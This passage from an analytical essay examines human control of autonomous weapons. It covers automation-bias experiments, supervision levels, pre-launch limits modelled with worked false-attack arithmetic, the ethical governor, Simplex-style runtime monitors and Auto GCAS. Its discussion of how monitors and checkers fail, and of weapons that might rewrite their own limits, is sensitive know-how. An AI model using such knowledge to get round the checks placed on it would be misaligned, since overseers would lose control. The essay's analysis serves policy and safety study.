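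In the first days of the 1991 Gulf War, computers directed Patriot fire and soldiers had no part in the decision, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Units later switched to a manual mode. Hawley recounts that the Army still came out of the war with great confidence in automatic operation, and that his warnings in 1992 had no effect.

### Experiments on automation bias

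Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them properly. It can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain looked for this bias in a task modelled on the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. The Navy foresaw strikes with as many as 128 missiles, in which an operator would have to choose quickly which one to send to a new target. After about an hour and a half of training, 64 students each worked through two scenarios using a paper table that showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect them. In one scenario, the table also ranked the missiles as a computer might. For half of the students, this ranking was wrong because they had intelligence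 that the computer's formula could not include.

Students decided faster with the recommendation (p < 0.001), whether or not it was correct. The recommendation made no significant difference to their overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but students given wrong advice made more errors than those given right advice (p = 0.024). Students given wrong advice also had extra intelligence to weigh, so some of their errors may reflect a harder problem. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause, but they were worried enough to drop the ranking from their next prototype, which showed operators the available missiles without recommending one.

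Other experiments found larger effects. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed wrong automated directives, even though they could have checked other evidence that contradicted the directives. In a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, which Cummings and Guerlain cite, pilots given good advice did better than unaided pilots, and those given bad advice did worse. This is a serious problem for supervision because supervisors are there to catch the machine's errors.

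The bias varies in strength. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

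*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

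Cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time and civilians 11.6 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, a similar ratio.) Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets better judges of when to trust advice. But in the practice rounds cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, about what guessing would give. People who are good at a task have better reason to keep their own answers, so the cadets may have changed theirs less often because they were better at recognising aircraft, not because they understood AI better.

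*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias. Participants were readier to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially when they expected high collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. One of the researchers, in a summary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), urges caution because this is a single study. Experiments by the Australian Army Research Centre, using realistic simulations involving lethal force, also suggest that people may sometimes ignore a decision aid.

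These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but they don't show that soldiers catch its mistakes. The Israeli experiment compared approval of software with approval of officers, and a person might trust software less than officers and still approve bad targets from both. Distrusting software can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the result. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew believed it was descending towards them when it was climbing.

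### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, set out five levels of human supervision in his 2016 essay *Staying in the Loop*. He adapted them from an older engineering scale that runs from manual work to full automation.

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable, and the ideal |
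| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that software supplies | Acceptable if the person deliberates as at level 1 |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that software has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack on a target that software has selected | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part | Unacceptable |

At level 1, Sharkey requires the person to understand the situation around the target, have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and be able to abort it quickly. His objection to level 3 draws on psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think fast, they tend to accept what is in front of them, suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence, so an operator shown a single recommended target can agree without deliberating. Level 4 is worse because the attack goes ahead unless the operator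 stops it, even if the operator is still undecided. The Patriot's automatic mode is at this level. According to Cummings, its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer in 2003, much less than the minute in the British account of the Tornado.

Sharkey's account of level 3 fits the Tomahawk experiment better than the Israeli one. In the Israeli experiment, people approved or rejected proposed strikes and were warier of the software than of officers. Sharkey's levels also don't account for the quality of the supervisor's information. The planners who chose the warehouse in Belgrade had far more time than any Patriot crew, but faulty maps still misled them. A person at level 2 can deliberate carefully over a list and never see a better option that the software left off. An operator at level 3 with an independent camera and ten minutes to look might well stop more mistakes than the Belgrade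 planners or the person at level 2.

### When supervision works

Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that on 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only the five missiles on his screen, and ground radars had not confirmed them. Petrov had knowledge that was not built into the satellite system, and he had some minutes to use it. However, he was not supervising a weapon, and nothing would have launched automatically if he had hesitated.

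Attacks that an operator calls off are hard to count because they seldom lead to an inquiry. Shooting down a friendly aircraft leads to several, so the public record probably makes supervisors look worse than they are.

Some measures have improved supervision in experiments. Skitka and two colleagues had people in a flight simulation justify their decisions, and Cummings reports that these participants made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but they released the weapon themselves than when the computer did everything. Having a decision to make seems to have kept them alert. In the Israeli study, explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation,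 although greater trust helps only when the software is right.

Such gains are harder to get in the field. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. After 2003 the Army added checks before a Patriot could fire and taught crews to question its classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer, and crews still changed jobs before they were fully proficient.

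### Nominal approval

A supervisor who has no realistic chance of changing the outcome provides only nominal supervision. The best-known alleged case involves Lavender, an Israeli system that identified more than 37,000 people as potential targets early in the Gaza war. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier's site, mentions reports that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong and that the system followed confidence levels that commanders had accepted. One person could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Whichever account is right, an army that says it reviews every target carefully should be able to show that it had the staff to do so.

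Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The evidence largely supports this for a single attack. Removing the crew would change few outcomes if they have only seconds to act, see only the weapon's own sensor data and have learned to trust it. Removing a drone pilot who can watch a truck for several minutes and see children climb out of it would change many more.

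Even weak supervision has some value over a series of attacks. The Patriot crews did not save the Tornado or the F/A-18, but people changed the procedure after the first loss and withdrew the authority to fire after the second. An unsupervised weapon with the same fault could repeat its mistake until it ran out of targets, ammunition or time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) addresses AI agents in general, which also act too fast and too often for anyone to review each step. It proposes that people set limits before the system acts, specify when it must hand a decision back (which a weapon without a communications link cannot do), and revise the limits after inspecting what it did.

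## Limits set before launch

Before launching a weapon they will not be able to watch, people can still limit what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. They can also choose a place without civilians. These limits do not require a radio link or an alert operator. But they depend on a prediction of what the weapon will encounter, and nobody can correct that prediction after launch.

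Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) wrote *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* for a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross. They divide the means of control into limits on the weapon (its targets, area, running time and effects), limits on its surroundings (such as fences, warnings and exclusion zones) and supervision. They argue that armed forces will need all three in most circumstances, and that where one is weak the others must be stricter. Without supervision, control depends entirely on the two kinds of limits, which they think could be enough only in "some narrow circumstances", and only for weapons that attack objects, not people. They also expect enemies to jam the link between weapon and supervisor, which makes strict limits more important even for a weapon that is normally supervised.

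Some experts at the 2019 workshop behind the framework expected better technology to let armies relax the limits. Others thought the law requires people to judge the context of an attack however good the machine becomes. Both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum, but the framework leaves open how strict any limit should be.

### Counting wrongful and correct attacks

In the early 2000s the American military was developing small munitions that would search a wide area and attack targets without an operator. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, worked out how often such a munition would attack the wrong thing. He multiplied the density of false targets, meaning objects similar enough in size or shape to fool the recognition software, by the chance that the munition attacks one when it meets it. This gives a number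 of false attacks per square kilometre. A simple version of the model is:

- expected wrongful attacks = density of lookalike objects × area × false-acceptance rate
- expected correct attacks = targets in the area × detection rate

Lookalikes are civilian objects that resemble the target to the weapon's sensors. The false-acceptance rate is the share of lookalikes that the weapon attacks, and the detection rate is the share of real targets that it finds and attacks. Both rates have to come from tests, which have their own problems. The formulas apply to a weapon that searches the whole area once and can attack everything it accepts as a target.

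In an invented example, an army sends a weapon to find four missile launchers in 100 km² of countryside, where there are 0.5 civilian vehicles per km². The weapon passes over 50 civilian vehicles and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of them as targets, so the army should expect one wrongful attack. The weapon detects 90 per cent of the launchers, so the army should also expect 3.6 correct attacks. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of wrongful attacks.

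| Setting | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one | Expected correct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 100 km², 2% false acceptance, 90% detection | 1.0 | 63% | 3.6 |
| Stricter threshold: 0.2% false acceptance, 60% detection | 0.1 | 10% | 2.4 |
| Smaller area: 25 km² holding three launchers, original threshold | 0.25 | 22% | 2.7 |
| Smaller area and stricter threshold | 0.025 | 2% | 1.8 |

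The stricter threshold prevents nine-tenths of the wrongful attacks and a third of the correct ones. The smaller area prevents three-quarters of the wrongful attacks and only a quarter of the correct ones, because the army knew where most of the launchers were. A randomly chosen quarter of the full area would contain one launcher and yield 0.9 correct attacks on average. Wrongful and correct attacks would then fall by the same proportion, and the army would only be using the weapon less.

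An army can also recover some of the correct attacks lost to a stricter threshold by using more weapons. If it sends two weapons with the stricter threshold over the whole area, one after the other, and their misses are independent, they find 84 per cent of the launchers between them. They make about 3.4 correct attacks and 0.2 wrongful ones, which is nearly as many correct attacks as under the original threshold and a fifth as many wrongful ones.

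### The target profile

Planners limit the target profile by choosing the type of target and setting how closely an object must match it. They cannot demand a perfect match because, as Gubrud (2015) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a missile that required complete certainty would never hit anything.

The number of correct attacks lost to a strict threshold depends partly on whether the weapon survives its attacks. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculated this loss for a munition that destroys itself in its first attack. In their example, which uses an assumed sensor, the munition looks for one target among an average of 25 lookalikes. At the threshold that maximizes its chance of attacking the target, it attacks the target with probability 0.535 and a lookalike with probability 0.318.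 If planners cap the probability of a wrong attack at 0.2, the chance of attacking the target falls to 0.483. Over 100 launches, the cap would prevent about 12 wrong attacks and about 5 correct ones.

Up to a point, a stricter threshold makes such a weapon more effective, because each wrong attack uses up the munition. According to the formula that Kish and colleagues derive, a weapon that accepted everything it met would attack its target in only about 4 per cent of launches. Even a commander who cares only about the weapon's effectiveness therefore has a reason to avoid wrong attacks. In this example, however, that commander will stop tightening the threshold at 0.318, where almost a third of the munitions still hit the wrong thing.

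If function is the only concern, the best schedule also loosens the threshold as the flight goes on, because a munition near the end of its search has little search time left to lose. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. In their example, a threshold that varies in flight does at most 3.4 per cent better than a constant one, so planners could keep the weapon's behaviour the same throughout its flight with very little loss of performance.

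The type of target matters because an object's legal status may change after launch. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use by the enemy, and may lose that status just as quickly. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. It is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. The ICRC's August 2026 working paper describes a bus that carries troops for a while but is back in civilian service when the weapon strikes. The bus might look the same to the weapon's sensors in both roles.

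Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. The ICRC argues that a weapon set to detect the sonar signature and shape of a type of military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but that one set to detect utility trucks used by soldiers may well attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. In the model, restricting the type of target reduces the density of lookalikes and the false-acceptance rate. The restriction hinders an army little when its targets are radars, but much more when it wants to cut supply lines and the enemy moves its supplies in ordinary trucks.

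Earlier drafts of the Geneva text contained this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not. In August, the ICRC asked states to restore it and to ban weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. A soldier can become protected from attack within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and a sensor may detect much the same movements when he lays down his rifle as when he is about to fire it.

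A target profile doesn't account for people near the target, so a weapon that recognises every tank correctly may still kill a family sheltering beside one. Planners can add a no-strike list, and Boulanin and colleagues suggest marking schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. The list helps protect buildings whose locations planners know in advance, but not civilians who have just stopped at the side of a road.

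### Area and time

A geographic boundary protects everything outside it as long as the weapon stays inside. Armies enforce a boundary by fixing the weapon in place, as with a gun on a ship, or by programming an area into a mobile weapon. A mobile weapon then needs a working navigation system and on-board components that keep it within that area. The weapon can't attack targets outside the boundary, including any that were inside when planners drew it but have since left.

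For moving targets, the area a weapon must search grows with the square of the delay. In the case Tan described, a swarm reaches a tank formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance found it. By then, a tank driving at 40 km/h in an unknown direction could be anywhere within about 13 km, a circle of roughly 560 km². With the traffic and original threshold from the invented example, searching that circle would lead to an expected 5.6 wrongful attacks. If the swarm arrived after 10 minutes, the circle would shrink to 140 km² and the expected number to 1.4. Delivering the weapon faster can therefore improve control as well as effectiveness, because planners can set a smaller search area that still contains the target.

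A time limit matters most for weapons that loiter. If ten civilian vehicles enter the 100 km² area every hour, a weapon that stays for two hours encounters 70 vehicles instead of 50, and expected wrongful attacks rise from 1.0 to 1.4. The weapon may also scan the same vehicles repeatedly. If each scan carried an independent 2 per cent risk of a wrongful attack, three passes over the original 50 vehicles would produce about 2.9 wrongful attacks. This is an upper estimate, because a weapon that correctly rejects a vehicle once will probably reject it again.

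The ICRC holds that changes which invalidate the planners' legal judgements become more likely and larger as a weapon operates over a wider area and for longer, especially in or near towns. It expects users to account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. This is much easier for a weapon that searches a stretch of sea for ten minutes than for one that circles a road network all afternoon.

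Some weapons, however, are designed to wait for a target. An enemy radar crew that knows how long a Harpy can stay in the air can keep the radar off for that long. This still helps the attacker, because a radar that is off cannot guide missiles, but the benefit lasts only until the Harpy leaves. A shorter time limit reduces that benefit along with the risk.

### The number of attacks

A limit on engagements caps the total harm a weapon can do but does little to improve the weapon's choices. If the weapon in the original example could attack only once and met vehicles and launchers in random order, its expected wrongful attacks would fall from 1.0 to about 0.19, and its expected correct attacks from 3.6 to about 0.81. With or without the limit, about a fifth of its attacks would be wrongful.

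The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008 to ban weapons that scatter explosives over an area, already includes a numerical limit. It exempts some munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must be able to detect and engage a single target object and have self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The ATACMS missile described earlier, with six submunitions, would have been under that limit. The ICRC recommends that users of autonomous weapons likewise limit the number of strikes in one operation.

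A cap on the number of attacks can also make the weapon fail its mission, even if nobody is hurt. It may use up its attacks on enemy decoys before it reaches a real launcher, or use its only attack on a burnt-out tank. Raising the cap gives it another chance to hit the launcher but also increases the risk that it hits a civilian truck.

### Places without civilians

A high false-acceptance rate does little harm where there are few lookalikes. If the 100 km² in the example were desert with only one civilian vehicle, the original weapon would make 0.02 wrongful attacks on average and still find 3.6 launchers. Jacques similarly expects a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert to produce far fewer false attacks than a search for a command van around a highway junction, even with the same sensor and software.

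Limiting an unsupervised weapon to areas without civilians doesn't make it less useful if its targets are all in such areas, but it rules out any target in a town. An enemy who knows the rule can also avoid these weapons by moving among civilians, though doing so would often violate the law.

Armed forces can also try to keep people out of the area where a weapon is active. Boulanin and colleagues explain that militaries do this at sea and in the air by declaring exclusion zones and warning ships and aircraft by radio to stay out. On land they can put up fences and signs. The history of mines is a reason not to rely on these measures. In 1996 states agreed on rules that included fencing and monitoring minefields, but a year later most of them decided that such measures could not make anti-personnel mines acceptable and banned them. Fences may fall down, signs may fade, and farmers may enter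 a marked field because they need the land.

An area without civilians can still contain lookalikes, which the weapon could mistake for targets. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down military aircraft by mistake. Planners who want to protect their own forces have to count them as lookalikes too, and keep them out of the area until the weapon has finished operating.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose civilian traffic in the invented example doubles after launch because people are fleeing a nearby town. The original weapon is now expected to make 2.0 wrongful attacks, and the chance of at least one rises from 63 to 86 per cent. That chance stays lowest with the stricter threshold, where it rises from 10 to 18 per cent. In the smaller area, it rises from 22 to 39 per cent. The number of correct attacks stays the same, so the army could not detect the change by counting destroyed launchers.

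Planners can allow for unexpectedly heavy traffic by basing the limits on the heaviest traffic they think plausible, but the weapon can then do less when traffic is normal. With the stricter threshold and the chance of any wrongful attack kept below 10 per cent, it can search about 105 km² at the original density, but only about 53 km² if planners allow for twice the traffic.

Errors are harder to plan for when every weapon repeats them. If the army launches a hundred weapons with the stricter threshold, each into its own 100 km², it should expect ten wrongful attacks in all. If the errors are independent, the total will almost certainly be between 3 and 20. But all hundred weapons run the same software. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the software makes no errors on civilian vehicles and a 1 per cent chance that it has a fault that makes it accept one in five as targets. The average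 false-acceptance rate is still 0.2 per cent and the expected total is still ten. The army will most likely see no wrongful attacks, but if the fault is present it should expect about a thousand.

In this case the limit on engagements becomes much more useful. If each of the hundred weapons could attack at most three times, they could not make more than 300 attacks in total, whatever was wrong with them. The army could also launch ten weapons first and inspect the results, so that a fault would cause at most 30 wrongful attacks before anyone noticed it. But inspection requires time and some way of seeing what happened.

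Sending a second weapon over the same ground is also less useful when both weapons make the same errors. Jacques expects munitions that follow the same path in the same direction to share many mistakes. If one mistakes a civilian truck for a launcher, the next may do so too, and both may miss a launcher behind a building. He recommends that they approach from different directions and along offset paths, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

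### LOCAAS and the weapons armies kept

The American Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small cruise missile meant to loiter over a battlefield and look for tanks, missile launchers or personnel. A briefing slide, *Critical Targets*, advertised a search area of up to 100 square nautical miles for one dispenser of four missiles. The benefits it listed included "minimum collateral damage" and the ability to tell fleeing missile launchers from other targets.

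If the four missiles divided that area equally, each would search about 86 km². With 0.5 civilian vehicles per km², as in the invented example, keeping each missile's chance of a wrongful attack below 5 per cent in the model would require recognition software with a false-acceptance rate of about 0.12 per cent, or fewer than one vehicle in 800. The software would have to maintain that rate while an enemy tried to disguise the launchers, and without missing too many of them. In 2005, Kish and colleagues considered a low probability of false attacks "crucial for making autonomous operation acceptable to the war fighter".

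The United States cancelled LOCAAS the same year, amid concerns about its reliability, controllability and legality, according to Gubrud. He does not establish which of these concerns, if any, led to the cancellation. Gubrud wants a ban on weapons of this kind and on any autonomous weapon that seeks a generic class of target. He would allow automated defences against incoming munitions if they had a supervisor and a limited range.

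The autonomous weapons that armies kept mostly operate within narrow limits. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes weapons that generally attack missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Because many of these weapons cannot move and people supervise almost all of them, their record is weak evidence that limits on target and place are enough by themselves. The Harpy comes closer to a test because it flies unsupervised against a very distinctive kind of target, but planners must still find out what else in the area emits similar signals.

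The ICRC worries that loitering munitions and a wider choice of targets are eroding these limits. The Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia illustrates that concern. Its operators had apparently given it a very small search area, but the area was in a city, so the limit did not protect people nearby.

The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS in Geneva called for states to limit target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements, and to keep each weapon within a defined perimeter. It also called for states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the attack. Planners would have little control if the software could rewrite their limits after launch.

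The text contains no figures, which is reasonable because an area size that is safe at sea may be reckless beside a motorway, but commanders then have to work out the figures themselves. The NGO Article 36 supported such limits in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, its comments on an earlier draft, but objected that users had no clear duty to understand a weapon and its effects in the context of use. The December 2025 text partly addresses this objection by calling for tests and training so that people understand a weapon's capabilities in its "expected use". A commander could still set the perimeter and time limit the text calls for without knowing how often the weapon mistakes trucks for its target on the road where it will be used.

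## Rules and monitors built into the weapon

A mobile weapon needs on-board components to keep it within the limits that planners set on where and when it operates. Some engineers want to enforce the law of war the same way, with a component that checks each attack and blocks any that the law forbids.

### The argument for architectural control

The reasoning behind such components is short:

1. People control a weapon only if something can block the attacks they have forbidden.
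2. Nothing outside an unsupervised weapon can block its attacks.
3. People therefore control an unsupervised weapon only if something inside it can block the attacks they have forbidden.

An ordinary bomb has no component that could block an attack, and nobody can call it back after release, but the crew still has a good deal of control over what it does because its effects are confined to a small area. If a bomb endangers people within 200 metres of its aim point, planners have about 0.13 km² of ground to examine before the aircraft drops it. A weapon that searches 100 km² could strike anywhere in an area about 800 times as large, perhaps an hour after anyone last checked it.

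A more defensible argument is that people must either confine a weapon's effects to what they can check beforehand, or give the weapon a way to block attacks they did not foresee. The less the planners can check, the more the weapon needs this safeguard. A Harpy searching for warship radars over an empty stretch of sea may hardly need one, but a munition that looks for trucks on a busy road needs a very good one, which may not be possible to build.

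The component also has to be at least partly separate from the software that picks targets. If that software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, a check that relies on the same classification will not catch the error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had the same problem, because they had only the system's own symbol to identify the aircraft.

### The ethical governor

The best-known design of this kind is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed with colleagues in the late 2000s with money from the US Army. The name refers to James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within a safe range of speeds. Arkin's version is a separate module between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It handles an attack as follows:

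1. The robot's controller proposes an action, such as firing at a group of soldiers.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". The robot counts a target as identified only if its certainty exceeds a threshold that people choose for the mission.
3. The governor compares these statements with its constraints. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a single match blocks the attack. If nothing prohibits the attack, the governor looks for an order that requires it, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys. Without such an order, it also blocks the attack.
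4. The governor estimates civilian harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release point that would destroy the target with the least harm and without breaking a prohibition. A table gives the acceptable harm for each of five levels of military necessity. If even the best release point exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon.
5. If some combination passes, the governor lets the attack go ahead. Otherwise the robot resumes its mission without firing, and the governor reports which constraint was responsible.

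The weapon holds fire by default. People can switch individual constraints on and off for a mission, but changing those that encode the law of war requires permission from two people.

Arkin's team tried the prototype in a simulator, with an aircraft programmed to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral at a cemetery inside a zone where the aircraft was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another scenario, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

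The convoy scenario exposes a weakness in the harm estimate. In the prototype's invented weapon data, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and endangered them within 20 feet. The aircraft carried four Hellfires. If their chances were independent, firing all four would have had a 59 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, with much less danger to the taxi. The algorithm does not compare these options, because it stops at the first weapon whose harm is within the limit.

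The tests also left out the hardest part of the task, identifying the enemy, because the simulated aircraft had already done this correctly. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification in war was a major assumption of their research. They had not yet settled how the governor should combine uncertain evidence. The governor also did not recognise a funeral. It checked how close the target was to a cemetery, so that prohibition would not have applied if the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field.

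It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever meant to use the design. Arkin told the journalist Hyman that researchers in his position hand in the finished project and get little or no feedback.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked component that watches a complex one and overrides it when it is about to break a rule. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the standard design, Simplex, in the 1990s. In Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the machine. It may be a neural network or a very large program that nobody can prove safe. A fallback controller performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a checker determines which of the two controls the machine.

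The checker has to act before the machine breaks a limit. Engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can always keep the machine safe. At each check, the checker calculates every state the machine could reach before the next check if the complex controller stayed in control. If any of those states lies outside the recovery region, the fallback controller takes over at once. The machine then stays safe whatever the complex controller does, as long as the engineers' model of the machine is right and its sensors are accurate.

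For a drone near the edge of its permitted area, the fallback could be a hard turn back towards the middle, and the checker must switch to it while the drone still has room to turn. For an attack, the obvious fallback is to hold fire, but this works only until the attack can no longer be stopped. A munition in the last second of its dive can at best steer towards emptier ground, and only if the monitor has already found some.

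The design suits weapons that use machine learning because engineers can leave the learned part unverified and concentrate on the checker and the fallback. DARPA supported related work in its Assured Autonomy programme. The programme's stated aim was to assure learning systems continually, during design and in operation, with air, land and underwater vehicles as the test problems (DARPA, 2020).

### Collision avoidance in fighter jets

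The best evidence that an automatic override can work in a combat aircraft comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Pilots of fast jets sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

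The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system. The laboratory also estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions. If so, using it across the whole fleet would prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

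Prevented accidents are usually hard to count, but in some of these cases there is little doubt that the system prevented a crash. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness under high g-forces over a range in Nevada. Auto GCAS took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

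A system that pulls up when there is no danger can ruin an attack run or a low-level approach, and if this happens often enough, pilots will want to switch it off. Air Combat Command's list of requirements puts activating only when necessary before preventing collisions. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment when its manoeuvre would still work. Public accounts give the number of saves but not the rate of nuisance activations. The Air Force has evidently found the rate tolerable. It added the system to the F-35 in 2019, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining it for F-16s in March 2026.

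Auto GCAS has an easier task than a monitor that protects civilians. Terrain hardly changes, so engineers can survey it years in advance, and climbing is nearly always the right fallback. The pilot can override the system, as Defence Blog points out, but nobody can override a monitor on an unsupervised weapon. Failures also leave wreckage for investigators to study, whereas a weapon that wrongly holds fire may leave no sign that anything went wrong. Some of these advantages also apply to a monitor that keeps a weapon inside a surveyed boundary, but not to one that has to detect a family sheltering beside a tank.

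### The cost of a cautious checker

A checker has to leave a margin for error, and the margin reduces what the weapon can do. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres a second and banks at 45 degrees to turn. Its turning radius is v²/(g tan 45°), or about 255 metres. The drone covers 25 metres in the half second the checker may take to react, and its estimate of its position may be wrong by 100 metres. A checker that considers only distance must therefore turn the drone back 380 metres from the boundary. The drone can then use 72 per cent of a square area measuring 5 km on each side. If jamming raises the position error to one kilometre, the drone can use only 24 per cent.

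Engineers can recover some of this area by making the checker account for heading, since a drone flying parallel to the boundary needs less room to turn. But this makes the checker more complicated and so harder to verify. A better navigation system would reduce the margin without complicating the checker, though it would make each drone more expensive.

False alarms also add up when a weapon has many rules. In the ethical governor, any one prohibition is enough to block an attack. If there were 20 prohibitions and each wrongly blocked 3 per cent of lawful attacks, independently of the others, the governor would block 46 per cent of them. Each rule would look accurate when tested alone, so an army has to test them together.

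The check can also take too long. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) presents a prototype for controlling AI agents in general, in which an enforcement layer queries a separate safety check before each action. If the answer is late, the layer blocks high-risk actions but may allow lower-risk ones if it logs them. Blocking an attack is sensible for a drone that can circle and try again, but if a naval gun has two seconds left to hit a missile, blocking its shot lets the missile through.

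### What a monitor can measure

Some rules depend on quantities an instrument can measure, while others depend on what people intend, what they are doing and how much a military gain is worth.

| Rule | What the monitor needs | Can it measure this? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack no more than three times | The number of attacks so far | Yes, with a counter |
| Stop after 40 minutes | The time since launch | Yes, with a clock |
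| Stay inside the boundary | The weapon's position | Yes, with an error that jamming can increase |
| Keep 500 metres from listed hospitals | Positions of the weapon, the target and the hospitals | Yes, if the list is complete and correct |
| Spare vehicles marked with a red cross | Recognition of the marking | Sometimes |
| Spare people who are surrendering | What a person means by a gesture | Not without interpretation |
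| Spare civilians | A person's role and conduct | Not without interpretation |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | The expected harm and the value of the military gain | Not without judgement |

Engineers can use familiar methods to build and verify a monitor for the rules at the top of the table. These rules are also the limits on place, time and number that planners set before launch. But the monitor depends on accurate data. A bomb carrying a list of protected buildings would still have hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade if the list had come from the same faulty maps.

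For the rules further down, engineers can prove how the weapon's software responds to its inputs, but not that those inputs are accurate. They might prove, for example, that a weapon never fires when its camera software reports a person within 200 metres. But if the camera software misses one group of bystanders in ten, the weapon could still fire near that group. The same problem limits every rule that depends on recognising people or objects.

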